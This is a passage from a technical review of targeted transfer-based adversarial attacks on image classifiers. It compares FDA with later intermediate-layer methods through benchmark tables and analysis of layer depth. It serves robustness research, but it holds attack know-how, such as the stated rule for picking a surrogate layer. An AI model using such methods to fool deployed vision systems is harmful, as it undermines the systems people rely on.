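### FDA in the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons describe or cite FDA but don't run it. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues added their method to six attacks that work on one image at a time, then tested it against two kinds of generator. They mention FDA only when discussing earlier work.

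Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than a hundred transfer attacks and test them in a common framework. They cite the Activation Attack and both 2020 FDA papers, but their tables of targeted attacks include none of the three.

The omission is not evidence that FDA performs badly. The standard test set assigns targets from across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so running FDA on it could take thousands of auxiliary classifiers. The lack of released code was already an obstacle for Zhao and colleagues. According to *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, researchers had also turned to attacks without auxiliary networks because these are more efficient.

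The benchmark does show how much competing attacks have improved. The table gives targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the usual budget. Swin is a transformer, whereas the FDA experiments used convolutional networks.

| Attack | Approach | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack | Maximizes the target score | 22.8% | 19.4% | 10.5% |
| Clean feature mixup | Mixes in features from ordinary images | 54.2% | 46.9% | 46.0% |
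| Everywhere attack | Attacks many parts of the image at once | 64.2% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Learning to transform | Chooses image transformations at each step | 80.5% | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| Naseer and colleagues' generator | Matches the target class's outputs | 71.8% | 32.8% | 30.5% |
| M3D | Trains a generator against two networks | 89.2% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

FDA's 43.5% on VGG-16 is not comparable with the results in that column, where it would come second to last. The logit attack reaches 22.8% on VGG-16 in this newer benchmark and 62.7% in Zhao and colleagues' paper, with the same surrogate architecture, budget and number of steps. The benchmark uses smaller images, and Wang and colleagues recommend updated ResNet weights that are harder to attack. The augmentation may also differ. The logit attack's results differ by about 40 points between the two setups, while FDA and the 300-step logit attack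 never differ by more than 20 points in the earlier table.

Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that attacks on intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on the logits. Of the three methods they cite as evidence, clean feature mixup does far better than the logit attack, but the other two do worse on every normally trained victim.

### The missing test

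Nobody seems to have compared FDA and the logit attack using the same pixel budget, images, number of steps and augmentation. Giving the 2020 version of FDA 300 steps might not make the comparison fair, because its binary cross-entropy probably saturates too. The auxiliary classifiers' sigmoid has the same form as Weng and colleagues' formula for a two-class softmax, with the classifier's logit in place of the target logit's lead over the other class.

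One of the 2020 results fits this inference. On noise images, with no limit on pixel changes and 20 times as many steps, four-layer FDA with output loss did only 8.5 points better on DenseNet-121 than it had on photographs. The extra steps would help little if the objective had stopped giving useful directions, although the lack of augmentation could also have limited the attack.

A better test would directly maximize the auxiliary classifiers' logits and the surrogate's raw target score for 300 steps with random resizing. The logit attack would run under the same conditions, and both attacks would also be run for only ten steps to show where any difference begins. The layer weights would need new values, because an unbounded logit from one layer could easily outweigh the others. Longer runs also increase the risk that FDA moves the features so far from those of real geese that it ends up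 exploiting errors in the auxiliary classifiers.

If FDA still outperformed the logit attack, its use of inner layers would be adding something that a well-run output attack lacks. If the logit attack caught up, much of FDA's lead in 2020 would have come from baselines that ran for too few iterations and used no augmentation.

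## Later attacks on middle layers, and what they show about depth

Several later attacks use a surrogate's inner layers without training a classifier for each target class. Most build on the long logit attack, which runs for hundreds of steps and uses random resizing. Their experiments compare a well-run output attack with and without the use of inner layers, which is close to the test that FDA never had. They give less evidence about which layer is best, since only one of them compared layers.

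### Self-universality: one change for two views of a photograph

The attack in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* looks for pixel changes that work on different parts of the same photograph. At each step, it crops a random region covering a tenth of the photograph's area, enlarges the crop to full size and adds the same changes δ to both versions. It then minimizes:

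J = H(x + δ) + H(c + δ) − λ · cos(f_L(x + δ), f_L(c + δ))

Here x is the photograph, c is the enlarged crop, and H is the surrogate's output loss for the target class. The last term is the cosine similarity of the two feature maps at layer L, weighted by λ = 0.001. A crop from a bulldog photograph may contain only grass, so the two versions have little in common except δ. Their features can become similar only if δ overrides most of the picture's content.

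The idea came from an experiment on DenseNet-121 that took pixel changes computed for one image and added them to other images. Changes from an attack with random resizing worked on more of the other images than changes from a plain attack, and they also transfer better between networks. The experiment compared only two attacks, and resizing could improve each kind of transfer separately.

To choose the layer L, the experimenters compared one layer from each of DenseNet-121's four blocks by average targeted success rate on other networks, and block 3 did best. They suggest that shallow layers represent low-level patterns such as edges, while the deepest layer is tied to the surrogate's own classification task. They then used the third of four candidate layers in ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception v3.

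The first version of FDA also transferred best from the end of block 3 in DenseNet-121, although it used a trained classifier there and this attack has none. But a comparison of four depths can't distinguish the end of a block from a layer halfway through it, and two studies would find the same best depth one time in four by chance. The researchers also ran this comparison with cross-entropy, which stalls in long runs. They found that their full attack keeps the gradient from vanishing, so block 3 may have transferred best partly because it was the best depth for preventing this.

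The inner-layer feature-similarity term accounts for most of the gain. With cross-entropy and an average over four surrogates, the ordinary attack reached the target class 9.8% of the time. Adding the crop raised this to 10.9%, and adding the feature-similarity term raised it to 15.6%.

### Mixing in features from ordinary photographs

In clean feature mixup, the inner layers get in the attack's way. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, kept the logit attack's objective but diluted the surrogate's features as they passed through the network:

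h′ = (1 − α) · h + α · h_clean

h denotes the attacked image's features at one layer, and h_clean denotes those of an unaltered photograph, either the original of the same image or another from the batch. The mixing share α varies randomly between 0 and 0.75 for each channel. In the ImageNet experiments, each eligible layer has a 10% chance of mixing at each step.

Suppose the attack has raised one channel from 2 to 10 to make a bulldog look like a goose. Mixing in the clean bulldog's value with α at 0.5 brings it back to 6. An attack that relies on this channel alone will often fail, so the optimization has to find several ways of producing the goose label. At least some of them are then more likely to work on another network.

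Byun and colleagues applied the mixing to all fully connected layers and to every convolution whose output has at most a sixteenth of the image's spatial size, rather than picking a middle layer. They say outputs usually reach this size after two pooling layers. If they mean area, as that remark suggests, the rule covers most of ResNet-50, including groups 2 to 4 and perhaps group 1. They left out the earliest layers because low-level features change a lot when the image is resized, and mixing them would disturb the attack too much. This reason concerns keeping the optimization stable and has no bearing on which features different networks share.

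The gains were large even without a choice of depth. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, mixing raised the average targeted success rate on nine other convolutional networks from 44.0% to 72.0%. With Inception v3, a much weaker surrogate, the rate rose from 4.9% to 32.9%. Mixing features helped more than mixing whole images, averaging 61.9% compared with 45.5% on ten difficult victims, with a different ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

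Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, added a second disturbance at the same layers. Clean features oppose the attack only by accident, so they also learned small feature changes that deliberately increase the attack's loss. The image has to succeed in spite of them:

min over x′, max over Δ: loss(x′, Δ)

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised the average across the same nine victims from 72.0% to 75.1%, and running two separately disturbed copies of the surrogate raised it to 77.4%. The disturbance has to stay moderate. When every eligible layer mixed in clean features at every step, the surrogate classified only 3.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, and the attack almost never worked.

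### Fine-tuning a finished image at one layer

Another approach starts with a finished adversarial image and takes about ten more steps at a middle layer. Feature-space fine-tuning first estimates how much each number in that layer's feature map matters to the target class. It takes the gradient of the target logit with respect to each number and averages it over copies of the image with random parts masked out. It does the same for the original class on the clean photograph, then maximizes:

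Σ (w_target − 0.2 · w_source) · f_L(x′)

Here w_target and w_source are the two sets of averaged gradients, and the sum runs over the whole feature map. If a channel increases the goose score and contributes nothing to the bulldog score, the attack raises that channel's activation. The attacker gets these weights from the surrogate, so the method needs no goose photographs.

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, observed that the images produced during fine-tuning tend to circle the edge of a region where the target class scores well. They averaged successive images to get closer to the region's center, giving each image 0.8 times the weight of the next. They also masked patches instead of single pixels and blurred the importance weights, so averaging may not account for the whole improvement over plain fine-tuning.

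They used the end of group 3 in ResNet-50, the end of block 3 in DenseNet-121, the tenth convolution in VGG-16, and the Mixed_6b module in Inception v3. The main text does not compare these layers with others.

Their experiments also include a targeted version of the Intermediate Level Attack, which only extends the starting attack's displacement. It uses no information about which features matter to the target class, yet it sometimes did as well as fine-tuning. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it raised the success rate of a cross-entropy attack from 44.9% to 61.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 60.4%. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, fine-tuning did better, raising the starting attack's success rate from 11.3% to 34.8%, compared with 27.6% for the Intermediate Level Attack.

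The earlier argument for FDA's feature-distance term used untargeted attacks to show that extending a movement helps it transfer. In these targeted tests, extending the movement at a middle layer raised success in nearly every case.

### What the inner layers add to a well-run attack

The table shows targeted success rates before and after applying each method. All the tests used the logit loss, a budget of 16/255 and the 1,000 contest photographs.

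| Addition to the logit attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, before | After | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-universality | 71.8% | 75.5% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 70.0% | 75.3% | 42.6% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuning with averaging | 70.0% | 78.6% | 42.6% | 60.1% |
| Clean feature mixup | 81.3% | 90.3% | 55.7% | 83.9% |

Using inner layers therefore improves a logit attack that already runs for many steps with augmentation. Extra computation can't explain the fine-tuning results, because the comparison attack ran for 200 steps and the fine-tuned one for 160 plus about ten. Although these methods differ from FDA, their results make it less likely that FDA's advantage in 2020 came entirely from weak baselines.

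Every method helped more with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate than with ResNet-50. The FDA results would suggest this pattern if DenseNet-121's output doesn't use some of the information in its inner layers. Some of the difference may come from how much room there was to improve, because an attack that already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points.

Gains over cross-entropy are larger but harder to interpret, because fine-tuning uses the gradient of the target logit, which also helps a stalled cross-entropy attack make progress again. That can't be the only cause of the gains, since cross-entropy followed by fine-tuning with averaging reached 50.3% from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, compared with 37.1% for 200 steps of the logit attack alone.

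The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues appears to contradict these results. Feature-space fine-tuning averaged 13.3% there, slightly below the logit attack's 14.8%, and self-universality averaged 10.8%. But in *TA feature FT*, the code page for the fine-tuning method, Zeng, Chen and Peng warn against this comparison. Fine-tuning is added to another attack, and the strength of the final image depends mostly on that attack. The benchmark normally builds methods of this kind on the plain momentum method, so the fine-tuning may have started from weaker images than the logit attack produced. Self-universality reached 6.2% on VGG-16 in the benchmark but 66.9% in its own paper, which suggests that the set-up matters more here than the choice of layer.

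### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information among them, instead of sliding filters over a grid. Byun and colleagues tested five transformers as victims, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Feature mixing raised targeted success against all five, but by very different amounts.

| Victim | Grid | Logit attack | With clean feature mixup |
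|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Constant | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| ConViT | Constant | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| PiT | Shrinks in stages | 6.8% | 24.7% |
| Twins | Shrinks in stages | 5.9% | 25.2% |
| LeViT | Shrinks in stages | 13.1% | 46.1% |

The three easier victims reduce their grids in stages, as convolutional networks do, while ViT and ConViT keep the same grid from the first block to the last. Features may therefore transfer better between networks that change scale at similar points, but five models with many other differences are too few to tell.

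None of these experiments compares depths within a transformer, so they don't show whether attack success peaks at the middle layers there. For a pure ViT surrogate, Liang and colleagues propose disturbing the outputs of all fully connected layers, which doesn't single out a middle layer. Their main experiments use ResNet-50 and Inception v3 as surrogates.

A depth sweep on ViT would help show whether attacks on convolutional networks favor the 14×14 stage because of its scale or because of how much processing comes before it. Scale and processing change together in a convolutional network, but a common version of ViT divides a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid of patches and keeps that grid throughout. Attack success on ViT should therefore have no sharp peak if scale is the reason, but should still rise and fall with depth if processing is.

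### Where the best layer lies

The next table lists the best single layers from the experiments and the layers that the fine-tuning attacks used. Position is the share of convolutional and fully connected layers up to that point.

| Attack | Surrogate | Training data | Layer | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Attack | DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | End of block 4 | 99% | Sweep |
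| Activation Attack | VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 512-filter convolution 1 | About 50% | Sweep |
| Activation Attack | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | End of block 2 | 31% | Sweep, very low success |
| FDA, fully connected classifiers | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | End of block 3 | 72% | Sweep |
| FDA, fully connected classifiers | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Group 3, block 5 | 74% | Sweep |
| FDA, fully connected classifiers | VGG-19 | ImageNet | 512-filter convolution 6 | 74% | Sweep, very low success |
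| FDA, convolutional classifiers | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | Block 3, layer 18 | 62% | Sweep |
| FDA, convolutional classifiers | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Group 3, block 5 | 74% | Sweep |
| FDA, convolutional classifiers | ResNet-50 | 15 broad classes | Group 4, block 1 | 86% | Sweep, with output loss |
| Generator guided by one target image | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Group 3 | 80% at most | Comparison of blocks |
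| Self-universality | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | Block 3 | 72% | Comparison of four depths |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | End of group 3 | 80% | Stated choice |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | End of block 3 | 72% | Stated choice |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | VGG-16 | ImageNet | Convolution 10 | 63% | Stated choice |

For networks trained on all of ImageNet, the layers chosen for these attacks cluster between 60% and 80% of the way through the network. This range is well past the halfway point, so "middle" is a loose name for it. In ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, it falls within the stage with 14×14 feature maps.

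The agreement is weaker than it looks because FDA's layers come from one research group, and later groups knew that work when they chose theirs. The layers in the fine-tuning rows are ones that experienced attackers thought would work, rather than the results of a sweep. The convention is also loose. On Inception v3, the self-universality attack used the Mixed_6e module and fine-tuning used Mixed_6b, which is three modules earlier and has the same grid size.

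The number of classes seems to affect which layer is best. The best layers were later in the ResNet-50 with 15 broad classes and in the DenseNet-121 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 is an exception, with its best layer near the halfway point. CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller than ImageNet images, so comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

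The evidence that the loss matters is weaker, because it rests on the Activation Attack's near-zero targeted success on ImageNet. An attacker's safest rule is therefore to start searching for a layer in the 14×14 stage of an ImageNet network, and to try later layers if the surrogate has only a few classes.

### Do late features belong too much to one network?

According to the 2020 explanation, features become specific to the surrogate after the best layer. If so, success should peak at the same layer for any attack on the same network. The self-universality comparison supports this on DenseNet-121, where block 3 gave better results than the earlier blocks or block 4, even though the objective was quite different from FDA's.

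However, all the later attacks also use the surrogate's output. Self-universality keeps the output loss, clean feature mixup maximizes the target logit, and fine-tuning uses that logit's gradient to measure each feature's importance. As with multi-layer FDA, the output must therefore contain something that other networks share. The explanation can then hold only in a weaker form, in which late layers add features specific to the surrogate but keep the shared ones.

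### Features that survive small changes

A second possibility is that middle layers depend more on robust features, patterns that small pixel changes can't easily disturb. Different networks may share these features more often than fragile ones. Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images, should strengthen robust features throughout the network. If robust features are why middle layers help, attacks on the output of a slightly robust surrogate should also transfer well, and using its middle layers should add less.

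Byun and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on weak adversarial examples. The table gives average targeted success over the five transformers.

| Surrogate | Logit attack | With clean feature mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.7% | 21.8% |
| Slightly robust ResNet-50 | 29.1% | 50.7% |

Changing the surrogate's training helped the output attack more than mixing features in an ordinary surrogate did, which fits the prediction. But mixing still added 21.6 points with the robust surrogate, compared with 16.1 with the ordinary one, so it must do something that robust training doesn't. Its relative effect was smaller with the robust surrogate, a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.8.

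The fine-tuning experiments by Zeng and colleagues are just as mixed. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, plain fine-tuning improved all five starting attacks on DenseNet-121. With a slightly robust ResNet-50, it still improved all five on VGG-16 and Inception v3, but it made four of them worse on DenseNet-121, where the logit attack, for example, fell from 78.6% to 76.0%. Robust features probably explain part of the benefit of middle layers, at least between similar networks such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Testing layers at different depths in ordinary and robust copies of one network would show directly whether the peak is flatter in the robust copy.

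### Moving the image toward real examples of the target class

*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains transferability in terms of the data rather than the layers. Separately trained networks usually agree on new photographs of geese, so an attack that makes an image more like a real goose photograph should work on all of them.

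The ideal direction for this is the gradient of log p(x | goose), the logarithm of the density of goose photographs at image x. Nobody knows that density, so Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the surrogate to make its own gradient approximate the ideal one. They wanted to minimize:

E ‖∇ log p_model(y | x) − ∇ log p_data(x | y)‖²

Expanding the square leaves one term that contains the unknown density's gradient. Integration by parts turns it into a second derivative of the model, which the attacker can estimate:

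E ‖∇ log p_model(y | x)‖² + 2 · E [tr ∇² log p_model(y | x)] + constant

The trace, tr, adds up the second derivatives for all the color values. Zhu and colleagues estimated it with one random direction per image and trained on this loss together with the ordinary classification loss.

Bayes' theorem shows why the two gradients normally differ:

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

A perfect classifier follows the left-hand side, which can lead away from typical geese, as FDA's auxiliary classifiers can. Making the gradient match the goose density therefore conflicts with classifying accurately. This may be why the fine-tuned surrogate lost some accuracy on ordinary test images.

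After this training, a plain 300-step attack on the output transferred extremely well. The table gives targeted success averaged over ten target classes.

| Surrogate | Victim | Plain attack, ordinary surrogate | Logit attack, ordinary surrogate | Plain attack, fine-tuned surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 2.7% | 57.8% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | 0.6% | 15.5% | 75.9% |
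| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 41.7% | 92.4% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | 0.3% | 13.6% | 84.5% |
| VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | 0.3% | 13.8% | 85.7% |

The VGG-19 results are the most striking, because it was by far the worst surrogate for FDA, yet its output transfers to other architectures about 85% of the time once the gradient changes. The preparation is slow, since fine-tuning ResNet-50 takes 20 passes through ImageNet at about eight hours each.

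This explanation predicts that attacks should transfer from a layer at any depth, including the output, if that layer's gradient points toward real examples of the target class. The results support that prediction, but they don't show that ordinary middle layers help for the same reason, because fine-tuning can change the weights of every layer. The results also fit the robust-feature explanation, because the first term of the loss penalizes large gradients, which makes the surrogate less sensitive to small pixel changes, much as adversarial training does.

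### Overfitting to the last layers

Optimizing at a middle layer might also help because it keeps the attack from exploiting some quirks of the surrogate's last layers. When the objective is a single class score, the attack can use any quirk in those layers' weights that raises the score. If this explanation is right, randomly disturbing the late layers should also help, even if the attack still aims only at the output.

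Clean feature mixup is good evidence for this. It adds no objective at any inner layer, and it produced the largest gains in the comparison of additions to the logit attack. The averaging result also fits. Using the same layers as plain fine-tuning, Zeng and colleagues gained 3 to 5 points over it in most of their logit tests with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Some overfitting therefore seems to remain even in an attack on a middle layer.

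Overfitting can't explain why attacks on early layers do badly, since these attacks use very little of the surrogate and should overfit least. Explaining their poor results still requires the 2020 account of early features.

Applying clean feature mixup to one layer group of ResNet-50 at a time would help distinguish these explanations. If the attack mainly exploits quirks of the last layers, mixing in group 4 alone should produce most of the gain. If mixing in group 2 or 3 worked just as well, the benefit would come from making the attack use more varied features, wherever in the network they arise.
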